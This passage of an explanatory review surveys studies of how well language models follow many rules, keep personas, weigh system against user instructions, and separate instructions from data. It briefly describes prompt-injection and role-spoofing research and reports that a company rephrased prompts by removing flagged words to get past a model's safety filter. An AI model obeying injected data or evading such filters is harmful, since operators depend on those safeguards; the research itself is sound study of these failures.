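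Position in the list mattered most at moderate densities. The researchers divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third, so a ratio above 1 means that a model missed later keywords more often. For most models this ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords and then fell back to between 1 and 1.5. GPT-4.1 mini had a ratio of 3.37 at 100 keywords and 1.62 at 500. Putting the important rules first may therefore help with a list of moderate length, but it helps much less once a model is missing keywords throughout the list. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tests combinations of rule count and format, cites this study and the one by Harada and colleagues and calls the decline "multiply-replicated".

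The IFScale scores went out of date within a year. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first retested three of the original models and got similar curves, which differed from the originals by under 3 points on short lists and about 10 points at 500 keywords. Newer models scored 100% at 500 keywords, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

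| Model | Keywords included | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99% on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 | Broke off some very long reports with an apology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High on lists of up to 5,000, erratic beyond | Used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half at 5,000 | A safety filter blocked many requests |
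| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Losses from about 750, nearly half missing at 2,000 | Mostly plain omissions |

This is a company's own result, without peer review, and no one seems to have confirmed it independently. Arize's samples were also small, with 92 calls to GPT 5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro in all, including trial runs. To get past Claude's safety filter, Arize removed words that another company's moderation system flagged, and it still had to retry many requests. But the improvement at 500 keywords, from a best of 68.9% to 100%, is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

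The 99% result on 5,000 keywords can be consistent with Vasileva's limit of five or six rules because the two results measure different things. At 99%, a report misses about 50 keywords, so hardly any report would satisfy every rule. A keyword is also an unusually easy rule because the model can satisfy it at any one point in the report, whereas a ban on commas applies to every sentence. Arize warns that its result doesn't show that a model would follow every kind of instruction in a long document.

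### A capacity measured in rules

Each keyword added to a report makes the task harder, because the new word has to fit into the same coherent text as all the others. Kutomanov, an independent researcher, argues that most tests of this kind therefore can't separate the effect of more rules from the effect of a harder task. In his own test, the model receives a meaningless string of one-syllable nouns and a list of substitutions, such as replacing every "lake" with "stone". No replacement word appears in the original text or is itself a word that another rule replaces, so applying one rule never changes what another requires.

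Kutomanov gave 2,958 of these tasks to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each task had between 1 and 256 rules, and together they called for 642,430 replacements. He used the results to estimate the model's instruction capacity, which he defines as the number of rules at which the probability of a correct replacement falls to a chosen level *q* when every other source of difficulty is at its minimum.

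The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 95% chance of success corresponds to ln 19, or 2.94. The model begins with a certain level of log-odds under the lightest load, each further rule has a price, and the capacity is the number of rules *m* that uses up the difference between the starting level and the target:

*a*(2) + *a*(3) + … + *a*(*m*) = starting level − target level

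Here *a*(*r*) is the price of the *r*th rule. The first rule is free because every task has at least one.

For GPT-4o mini, Kutomanov's fitted constants add up to a starting level of 18.82. If all tasks were equally hard, the target for *q* = 0.95 would be 2.94, so the level could fall by 15.88 and still meet it. He finds that doubling the length of the list lowers the level by 0.43, and that a rule in position *r* lowers it by a further 0.041 × (*r*^0.74 − 1). The second reduction is negligible for the first few rules and reaches about 0.6 for the fortieth. If each rule's effect combines these two reductions, rules 2 to 40 lower the level by 15.41 and the forty-first would lower it by another 0.61, so the capacity is just under 41 rules. Kutomanov publishes a lower figure of about 37 to 38 rules because he also allows for some tasks being harder than others.

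On this reading, the sum includes the position penalty of every rule, although each replacement uses only one rule. The capacity is then more useful for comparing models on a common scale than for predicting that a prompt with 38 rules will go wrong 5% of the time. Its reference conditions are also artificial. A text with 38 different words to replace must be long if replacements are rare, so the other loads can't all be at their minimum.

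Compliance also depends heavily on how often the model has to apply the rules. Instruction density doesn't measure this, because it only counts the rules. With eight rules and a text made up of only eight different words, all of which needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. Kutomanov puts the capacity at about 18 or 19 rules when every word needs replacing.

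### What counts as a failure

A missing keyword is weak evidence of what the model was doing. The model may have ignored the rule, tried to fit the word in and run out of room, or spent the response discussing the list. A modified keyword is more informative, because a model that writes "strategic" when the rule requires "strategy" has probably tried to follow the rule and failed.

A keyword search also can't distinguish using a word from mentioning it. A response that said "the list mixes financial terms such as 'revenue' with terms about customers" would get credit for "revenue" even though it isn't a business report. IFScale partly guards against this. Jaroslawicz and colleagues instructed the model not to simply repeat the constraints, and they prompted it again whenever a response was a bare list of words, a refusal of fewer than 20 words, or rated incoherent by another model. But these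 retries also remove some of the responses of most interest here, and a fluent commentary on the list might still get through.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models generally kept working on the task. On StyleMBPP, the share of functions that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as Harada and colleagues added style rules, which couldn't have happened if the models had started commenting on the rules instead of writing code. In IFScale, most models' business reports also stayed coherent as the keyword lists grew, even counting the attempts that Jaroslawicz and colleagues had discarded. The main exceptions were o3 and o4-mini. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

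Llama 4 Maverick's results suggest that its responses sometimes differed sharply between runs. At 500 keywords, it included an average of 27.7% of them, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points over five runs. A spread that wide requires something like one run with nearly every keyword and four with about a tenth of them. It isn't clear from the scores whether, in the successful run, the model used the words in a report or listed them in a way that the filter missed.

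In Kutomanov's test, a response that only described the rules would be classed as losing the structure of the text. A third of GPT-4o mini's answers lost the structure, but the two forms he reports are answers that skip, merge or add lines and answers that stop early. How often answers lost the structure depended on the length of the text and the share of words to replace, not on the number of rules.

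The closest example to describing comes from Arize's rerun. On some of the longest lists, GPT 5.5 began a report, then stopped with an apology that it "cannot be produced in full within the practical response limits of this interface" and a note that the request called for 4,000 exact terms in a coherent business report. This counts as describing because the model restated the rules accurately instead of following the rest of them. But it had begun to act under the rules and gave a practical reason for stopping, so it had not mistaken the list for a document to review. Arize reports that such messages appeared occasionally but gives no count, so we can't tell how their frequency changes with the number of rules.

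## Is the loss due to the number of rules or the length of the text?

When a baking site expands its assistant's prompt from five rules to fifty, the prompt also becomes several times longer. If the assistant then starts giving temperatures in Fahrenheit despite a rule to use Celsius, the new rules may be competing with that rule, or the model may do worse with longer prompts in general. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with an experiment that only adds rules.

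The mix of rules may also change as their number grows. The prompts in *Prompt Design at Scale* contain between 10 and 160 rules. Every prompt includes five fairly demanding rules, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs, and the rest require or forbid particular words. The demanding rules make up half of the shortest list but only 3% of the longest, so the average rule gets easier. For this reason the study relies mainly on the all-rules rate, but that rate would fall with more rules anyway.

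### Separating the two with three prompts

Three prompts are enough to separate length from density, provided that all three contain the same ten rules and the experimenter scores only those ten. The percentages here are invented:

| Prompt | Rules | Length | Share of the ten rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 500 tokens | 95% |
| Padded | The same 10, plus filler | 5,000 tokens | 90% |
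| Crowded | The same 10, plus 90 others | 5,000 tokens | 70% |

The short and padded prompts differ only in length, so the 5-point loss between them is due to length. The padded and crowded prompts are the same length, but the crowded one has 90 rules in place of the filler, so the further 20-point loss is due to the density of rules. Comparing only the short and crowded prompts would show a 25-point loss, but not how much of it was due to each cause.

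The filler must not contain anything the model could take as an instruction, so it could be an essay on the history of bread but not a second style guide. Filler between the rules and the visitor's question moves the rules further from the point where the model starts to write, whereas filler above the rules only lengthens the prompt. The three prompts can't show whether crowding does more harm in a long prompt than in a short one. Testing that would take a fourth prompt with 100 rules in 500 tokens, or five tokens per rule.

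### More text, same task

Longer input can reduce a model's performance even when the task stays the same. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by inserting Paul Graham's essays between the evidence for a problem and the question about it. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B retrieved the evidence almost as well as before until the input reached about 30,000 tokens, but they became worse at solving the problems.

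A test of Qwen3 models shows how much this depends on the task. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the 8B version three tasks at several lengths, with 30 trials at each. The first was to retrieve four facts from the text, and the second was to find the most common words. The third was six-step tracking, in which the steps are scattered through the text and each depends on the one before. For instance, one line might give a variable a value, and a much later line might copy that value into another variable.

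| Input length | Four facts | Common words | Six-step tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 |
| 16,000 tokens | 30/30 | 29/30 | 9/30 |
| 28,000 tokens | 30/30 | 27/30 | 10/30 |

The 14B and 32B versions scored 30/30 on tracking at all three lengths. Verma left out the 8B model's result at 8,000 tokens because his records of it disagreed, so we know only that its decline began somewhere between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

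This tests whether a model can track a value through six steps rather than whether it obeys instructions. A ban on exclamation marks requires no such tracking, so the result is more relevant to rules that depend on earlier events, such as "offer a discount only if the customer has already complained twice". It also means that a model might pass a recall probe on a long prompt and still be unable to work out what such a rule requires.

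### Varying each load separately

Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, extends his word-replacement test from GPT-4o mini to seven models. He varies the number of rules, the length of the text to rewrite and the replacement density, which is the share of the text's vocabulary that the rules require the model to replace. He also records each rule's place in the list and each word's place in the answer, and uses a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

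His earlier paper counted only whether the right replacement stood in the right place. The new one distinguishes three ways to go wrong. A model can lose its place in the text, it can keep its place but replace a word wrongly, or it can apply a rule to a word that no rule covers, which Kutomanov calls a misfire. He measures how well a model keeps its place by lining up its answer with the correct one:

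synchronization = matched words / (matched words + omitted words + inserted words)

A word counts as matched if it stands in the right position, even if it is the wrong word. Suppose a model rewrites a 100-word text but skips one ten-word line and writes another twice. Its synchronization is 90/110, or 82%, even if it made every replacement correctly in the lines it matched.

The three measures combine into the share of the answer that is correct:

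synchronization × [*d* × correct replacements + (1 − *d*) × (1 − misfires)]

Here *d* is the replacement density. In the original GPT-4o mini data, synchronization was 66.8%, the model made 94.6% of the replacements correctly where it had kept its place, and it misfired on 0.66% of the other words. About a tenth of the matched words needed replacing, so the formula gives 66%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first factor, synchronization, which means the model mostly failed to copy a long text in order rather than to follow the rules. At most 16% of the failures in the earlier paper were wrong replacements by a model that had kept its place.

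Adding rules and lengthening the text had different effects, which also varied from model to model:

| Model | More rules: keeping place | More rules: replacing correctly | Longer text: keeping place | Longer text: replacing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No clear effect | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Better | Worse | Better | Worse |
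| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No clear effect | Worse | Worse | Little change |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Better | Little change | Worse | Worse |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Worse | Little change | Little change | Worse |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Synchronization fell in only two models as rules were added, and Kutomanov finds the effect too small to matter in practice. More rules did make five of the seven models worse at the replacements, the exceptions being Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. All seven models handled rules near the end of the list less well than rules near the start. This position effect probably explains why Lightning has the lowest instruction capacity of the seven, at 10 rules, although the total number of rules hardly affected how well it made the replacements.

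Three models kept their place better with more rules, and Kutomanov doesn't explain why. One possible reason is the variety of the text. He defines replacement density as the number of rules divided by the number of different words in the text, so at a constant density, doubling the number of rules also doubles the number of different words. A more varied text repeats itself less, which may make it easier for a model to keep its place. In the original GPT-4o mini data, loops and returns to earlier passages occurred mainly in very long texts with few rules. The test may therefore not have fully separated the number of rules from the variety of the text.

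Its length measure also differs from the filler in the padded prompt, because a longer text gives the model more to write as well as more to read. All seven models became worse at keeping their place and at replacing words as their answers went on. Replacement density had the strongest effect. Going from the rarest replacements to replacing every word multiplied the odds of losing the place by 100 in Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and by far more in the other models. But the same change made both Gemini models better at the replacements, perhaps because "replace every word" is a simpler pattern than "replace some of them".

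### When the length comes from a conversation

In a chat, the prompt grows with every exchange while the rules in the system prompt stay the same. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested how this affects a persona. They assigned eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character's life. Others consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as for a shortbread recipe or a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. They repeated the experiment with no persona.

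The models stayed in character less well as both kinds of conversation went on. The drop was significant as early as round 7 with ordinary requests, but only in the last rounds of the interviews. The models' answers to personality questions also became more like those of the same model without a persona, and by the end a program found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two. Larger models declined less. An automatic judge gave most of the scores, and on a sample of replies it was within one point of a human rater 94% of the time, on a five-point scale.

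The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, which fit well within each model's context window, so the persona was always in the input. The amount of text was also not the only cause, because the two kinds of conversation still differed when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared them at equal length. Repeated interview questions about the character's childhood remind the model of its role in a way that a request for a recipe doesn't.

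Models may keep following some kinds of rules longer than others during a conversation. Kutomanov summarises a 2026 study by Yeran Gamage in which Mistral Large 3 obeyed 73% of the prohibitions in its system prompt at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but carried out the required actions every time. Each required action the model performs leaves a trace in the conversation that may serve as a reminder, while an obeyed prohibition leaves none.

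### When earlier replies contradict the rule

A model reads its own earlier replies as part of the conversation. Once a few of them have slipped out of character, they become examples of how to answer, so a persona might fade because of these examples and not because of the conversation's length. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) directly tested the effect of such examples. A user tells the model to answer every question in a certain way, for instance with the word "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU" each time. The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own answer.

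They ran this on 13 models. In five versions of the test, the instruction called for a fixed word or sentence. In eight others, it called for a full answer of a certain kind, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. These are the shares of final answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all the numbers of contrary replies:

| Model | Fixed word or sentence | Full answer |
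|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% or 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |
| Mean of the 13 models | 27% | 43% |

(The paper gives both figures for GPT-5.2, and the mean leaves out the two reasoning versions.)

Length can't explain most of this. On the fixed answers, GPT-5.2, Hermes-4 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B followed the instruction half the time or less after a single contrary reply, which adds only a short question and a word or a sentence. With 50 contrary replies, length and distance might also contribute. Camassa and Shiller report no runs in which the earlier replies were just as long but obeyed the instruction, so it is unclear how much length and distance matter there.

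How often a model followed an instruction also depended on its content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions 87% of the time when they called for a true statement or for "I love being helpful", and 6% of the time when they called for the opposite. Models also seem to follow instructions more often when the required answers vary. In a follow-up, three models followed an instruction to sort questions into "science" and "humanities" nearly as rarely as one to repeat a fixed word, even though sorting required them to read each question. They followed an instruction to write a few sentences about a random animal or place at least as often as those calling for other full answers, even though it meant ignoring the question. Tests with one-word rules may therefore exaggerate how easily examples override the rules of a real assistant, whose replies vary.

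Chain of thought, or reasoning before the answer, helped both models Camassa and Shiller tried it on, but it didn't always work. After eight replies of "EU", Hermes-4 70B wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted "USA" and that it would correct the mistake, but it still answered "EU".

For the fixed answers only, the researchers also asked the models, just before the last question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the earlier replies. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time. This is only about 10 points better than always predicting that the model would copy the earlier replies, which would have been right 73.2% of the time because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these runs. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction in 93% of its runs but predicted this in only 14%. Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did. The share of runs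 in which the model followed the instruction fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2.

### Three explanations

A model that stops following a rule in a long prompt may no longer find the rule when it needs it. It may find the rule but give more weight to examples that contradict it. Or it may have come to treat the rule as background, part of a document that it has read but need not obey. Two tests would distinguish these explanations:

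| Explanation | Can the model state the rule when asked? | Does it follow the rule in an equally long conversation without contrary examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not retrieved | No | No |
| Rule outweighed by examples | Yes | Yes |
| Rule taken as background | Yes | No |

The contrary-reply experiment points towards the second row, but it can't answer the table's second question because every conversation contained at least one contrary reply. Every model became much less likely to follow at least some of its instructions as contrary replies accumulated, and Hermes-4 70B could still restate its instruction in its reasoning. In another run, after 43 French translations, its reasoning mentioned the user's request for Russian but described it as probably a mistake. Telling models that the earlier replies were not their own raised the rate at which Gemma 3 12B followed its instruction from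 14% to 54%. The evidence from this message is mixed, however, because it also repeated the instruction, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 100% to 52%, with only 15 trials at each number of replies.

The fading personas are harder to interpret. We would expect a model to return to its default behaviour whether it no longer retrieved the persona or treated it as background. The models answered questions about the character's past less well as the conversations went on, which suggests some loss of retrieval, since these questions come close to testing recall. But they are an imperfect test, because the judge compared whole answers with reference answers, and a model can know a good deal about Lestat without any persona in its prompt.

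Losing access to a rule doesn't always end the behaviour, either. In a 2026 experiment, which Kutomanov also summarises, Vardhan Dongre and colleagues blocked models' access to their instructions partway through a conversation. Llama and Qwen models failed, but a Mistral model partly kept up the behaviour, presumably because it still had access to its own earlier replies.

The word-replacement test gives little support to the idea that models treat rules as background. Where GPT-4o mini kept its place, it mostly applied the rules correctly, and when it misfired, it applied them too widely. However, the test could easily miss that a model also commented on the rules, because the scoring discards opening and closing lines that contain no word from the task.

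The reasoning of Hermes-4 70B comes closest to describing a rule instead of following it. The user had asked for "I hate being helpful", and eight earlier replies had said the opposite. The model reviewed the conversation as an observer would, speculated that the user was documenting the assistant's failure, and concluded that the assistant must be programmed to respond positively. The user saw only the final reply, "I love being helpful".

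## How does a model tell an instruction from a text to read?

On the baking site, the system prompt and the visitor's question are separate messages, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages and adds special tokens that mark where each one begins and who it is from. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, a conventional model represents a token by the same list of numbers, its embedding, wherever the token occurs. The word "Celsius" therefore has the same embedding whether it appears in a rule, a customer's email or an essay on thermometers. The model has to infer from the context whether to obey the sentence containing it.

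*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue that a model could use to identify a message's role. One is structure, meaning the tokens around each message. The other is content, since a short request probably comes from a user and a block of JSON probably comes from a tool. A model that relied only on content would assign the same roles without those tokens. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the role a model perceives depends more on a passage's style than on its tags.

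The two clues can conflict when the text is a rule document. If the baking site's system prompt is written like an essay on good customer service, its style suggests a text to read, even though the markers suggest instructions.

### Shortcuts to a role

A model can seem to tell roles apart while relying on other cues. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user's text could be read as either material for that task or a request. In one example, the task was to predict whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply was "Hypothetical".

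After training, the model kept to the task in the system message much more often. The researchers then swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model guided by roles should now have obeyed the text that had been in the user message, but the outputs hardly changed. The model had apparently learned to obey certain kinds of task, whichever message they appeared in.

Training on swapped examples reduced this problem, but the researchers found another. In the training data, the system message contained only the task, so the task always came first. When they put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task, the model often followed a competing request from the user instead, and in one test its success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the task. Putting empty filler before the task also made the model less likely to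 follow it, and so did merely renumbering the tokens so that the task seemed further from the start. Wang and colleagues infer that the model gave special status only to the first few tokens and treated the rest of the system message like the user's text.

Here an instruction lost its status as an instruction even though it was marked correctly. This suggests a risk in opening a system prompt with a page of company history. But the model was small and its training narrow, and examples with material before the task again reduced the problem. The model also followed a different instruction rather than commenting on the one it should have followed.

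### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a measure of how well a model keeps the two apart. They divide the input into a task *s*, which the model should carry out, and data *d*, which it should only process. They then add an extra instruction *x*, called a probe (not to be confused with a recall probe), to one part or the other. In principle, the separation score is the average difference between the model's outputs in the two cases:

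separation = average of *D*( output for (*s*, *x* + *d*), output for (*s* + *x*, *d*) )

Here *D* is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero, because *s* followed by *x* + *d* is the same text as *s* + *x* followed by *d*.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, since a model has far too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a telltale answer, which they call a witness. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in an analysis of sentiment, so its presence indicates that the model answered the probe. The dataset, SEP, has 9,160 such cases, and two scores summarise the results:

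separation = probes executed in the instruction part but not in the data part / probes executed in the instruction part

utility = probes executed in the instruction part / all probes

Suppose that a model receives 100 probes, each once in either part, with these invented results:

| | Executed as data | Not executed as data |
|---|---|---|
| Executed as an instruction | 60 | 20 |
| Not executed as an instruction | 4 | 16 |

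The model executed 80 of the 100 probes when they appeared as instructions, so its utility is 80%. It left only 20 of those 80 unexecuted when they appeared in the data part, so its separation is 20/80, or 25%.

A low separation score means that the model executes text it should only have processed. The present question concerns the opposite error, in which a model treats a rule as text to read. That error can occur only in the bottom row, which holds the 20 probes that stood among the instructions and had no effect:

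instructions not executed = 1 − utility

The separation score excludes this row. A model that executed 4 of 100 probes when they were given as instructions, and none when they were given as data, would score 100% even though it failed to execute the other 96 instructions.

The bottom row gives only an upper limit on the error, and only if the witness is reliable. A model may also miss a probe because it doesn't know the answer, or because it does the main task and ignores the extra one. A reply that merely remarked on an odd question about crows in the task description would fall in the same row. Asking each probe on its own would at least identify the questions that the model can't answer. The witness can also appear when the model hasn't followed the probe. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that it may occur inside another word or in a passage where the model only quotes the probe, which is mention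 rather than use.

### High separation with few instructions followed

The 2024 scores are now history, but they show how far the two errors can diverge:

| Model and treatment | Separation | Utility | Instructions not executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 95.3% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
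| Llama-2 7B, further training | 93.3% | 16.5% | 83.5% |

Without any special treatment, Gemma-2B, a very small model, had the highest separation of the nine models. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, which would keep them from executing a probe whether it appears in the data or among the instructions.

In the last row, Llama-2 was trained to prefer answers that leave out a probe in the data, and it then left out most probes in the instructions too. It may have learned to ignore any request that looked out of place. Across the seven open models, this training raised average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%, so teaching a model not to obey data can also teach it to disregard rules.

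The best prompt for GPT-4 avoided this trade-off by putting the task and the data in labelled blocks and stating which block to follow. However, the researchers caution that GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it helped write the dataset.

ASIDE, the method in the 2025 paper, instead builds the distinction into the embeddings. It pairs up the numbers in each data token's embedding and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), while instruction tokens keep their usual values. Each token's embedding then shows the model whether the token is instruction or data. After the same training on ordinary instructions, separation was 12.3 points higher than in a standard design for Llama 2 7B and 44.1 points higher for Mistral 7B. Qwen 3 8B, the newest of the models tested, improved too. Utility changed little in most models, so their gains didn't come from ignoring more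 instructions, but Mistral's may have, because its utility fell. ASIDE also requires someone to decide in advance which tokens are data. That works for an email program, but not when a user pastes in a rule document without saying whether the model should follow it or only read it.

Later "utility" figures on SEP may measure something else. *SecPO* (2026), for instance, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to compare each reply with a fixed reference reply on examples without an injected probe. The resulting win rate measures answer quality, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of instructions a model failed to execute.

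### The same sentence under different labels

Moving a probe from one part of the prompt to another changes its position as well as its status. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, held the position fixed. They put a sentence before each of 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. The sentence stated that a chosen wrong option was the answer, and only the label before it varied, for example "Instruction:", "Reference:" or "Example:". The adoption rate is the share of questions on which the model gave that wrong answer.

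| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | Adoption, no label | Adoption, "Instruction:" | Adoption, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

The labels with the highest and lowest adoption rates differed by 56 to 84 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:" on 421 of the 500 questions, and the reverse never happened. "Reference:" had an adoption rate of 80.2%.

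In all four models, adoption was higher under "Instruction:" than with no label, and it was lowest under "Example:". But adoption didn't always rise with the authority of the label. In Llama-3-8B, it was highest under the made-up label "Zorple:", at 88.4%.

Part of this effect was present before the model wrote anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the log-probability of the wrong option minus that of the correct one averaged +9.2 under "Instruction:" and −5.7 under "Example:". If the logarithms are natural, these averages correspond to odds of nearly 10,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong option under "Instruction:" and about 300 to 1 against it under "Example:".

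A label also affected other labels inside it. In this test, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 82.6% of the time under "Reference:", but only 28.2% of the time when the whole labelled sentence was placed inside an "Example:". With "Instruction:" inside "Example:", the rate was 5.8%. The outer label works rather like quotation marks, presenting the order as an example of an order.

The effect depended on how easily the model could reuse the sentence. When the wrong answer was inside a short passage, the gap between "Instruction:" and "Example:" shrank to 16 points. On school arithmetic problems that required a calculation, GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong answer from a misleading earlier solution.

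This is strong evidence that a single word can change what a model does with a text. However, Zhu and colleagues tested claims about an answer, not rules of behaviour, and a model that disregards a false claim labelled as an example has made no mistake. To see whether their result applies to the baking site, one would have to put "Answer in at most three sentences" under each label and measure the length of the replies. The model would probably follow the rule less often under "Example:", but how much less is unknown.

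### When the system and the user disagree

A rule in the system prompt should have more authority than one in the user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of rules that no reply can satisfy together, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". The study combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs and tested each pair both ways, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task. The six models tested date from 2024.

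When given one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed only the system's rule in 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, averaged over several versions of the prompt. Stating that the system's rule must always be followed raised GPT-4o's rate to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, the best result for any model.

The researchers then put both rules into the user's message and attributed them to people of different standing. The table counts only replies that satisfied exactly one rule, and gives the share that followed the one with the higher standing:

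| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* paper over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social standing influences models more than system and user roles do. Their results can also be read differently. Because each rule took both positions equally often, a model unaffected by standing would score 50%. Qwen-7B's 14.4% is much further from 50% than its 65.8%, so placement affected it more than social standing did, but in the wrong direction. It favoured the rule in the user's message, perhaps because the task was there too. Claude's 32.4% is also below 50%, so naming a chief executive gave a rule no advantage.

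Some replies talked about the rules by mentioning the conflict between them. This happened in 0.1% of replies from Qwen-7B, 12.0% from GPT-4o and 20.3% from Llama-70B. The researchers removed these remarks before checking the rest of each reply. Of the GPT-4o replies that mentioned a conflict, 47.9% followed the system's rule, 0.7% followed the user's and 51.4% followed neither. Roughly 6% of all GPT-4o replies therefore commented on the rules and followed neither, and the figure for Llama-70B is about the same.

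That 6% may contain replies that describe the rules instead of following them, but it also includes sensible requests for clarification and failed compromises, such as a letter in both English and French. Because the rules contradicted each other, commenting on them was often reasonable. The rate can't be applied to a prompt like the baking site's, whose five rules are compatible.

### Instructions inside an output form

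Many companies require a model's output to fit a schema, a form with named fields that another program can read. Each field can have a description, which developers usually regard as information about the field. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested whether models treat these descriptions as instructions.

The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages by the order of their argument, for instance conclusion first and reason second. The four categories had meaningless names such as "tomil", so a model couldn't guess what they meant. Lin put the same definitions in the system prompt, the user's message or the schema. She also ran a conflict test, with the correct definitions in the system prompt and the same definitions attached to the wrong categories in the schema. These are the accuracies with the models' reasoning switched off:

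| Model | System prompt | User's message | Schema | Correct in system prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 68.3% | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 93.3% |

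GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 used the definitions less well from the schema than from the system prompt, and they largely disregarded the schema when the two conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. It scored 7.1% in the conflict test, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly applying the schema's wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 scored 100% with the definitions in any of the three places but lost 27 points in the conflict test. Equal scores without a conflict therefore don't show that a model gives two places equal authority.

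In a set of 48 messages, one message changes the score by about two points, so small differences in the table mean little. Lin also tested several fields at once and found no reliable effect of placement. Still, the larger losses in the conflict test show that calling a text a description doesn't prevent a model from acting on it.

Models used the schema better when it had a reasoning field before the category field. GPT-4.1 rose from 77.1% to 97.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 53.8% to 77.5%. Lin doesn't report results for the same field with the definitions in the system prompt, so the gain may have come from a general benefit of writing out the reasoning rather than a change in how the models treated the schema.

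### Answering as someone or about someone

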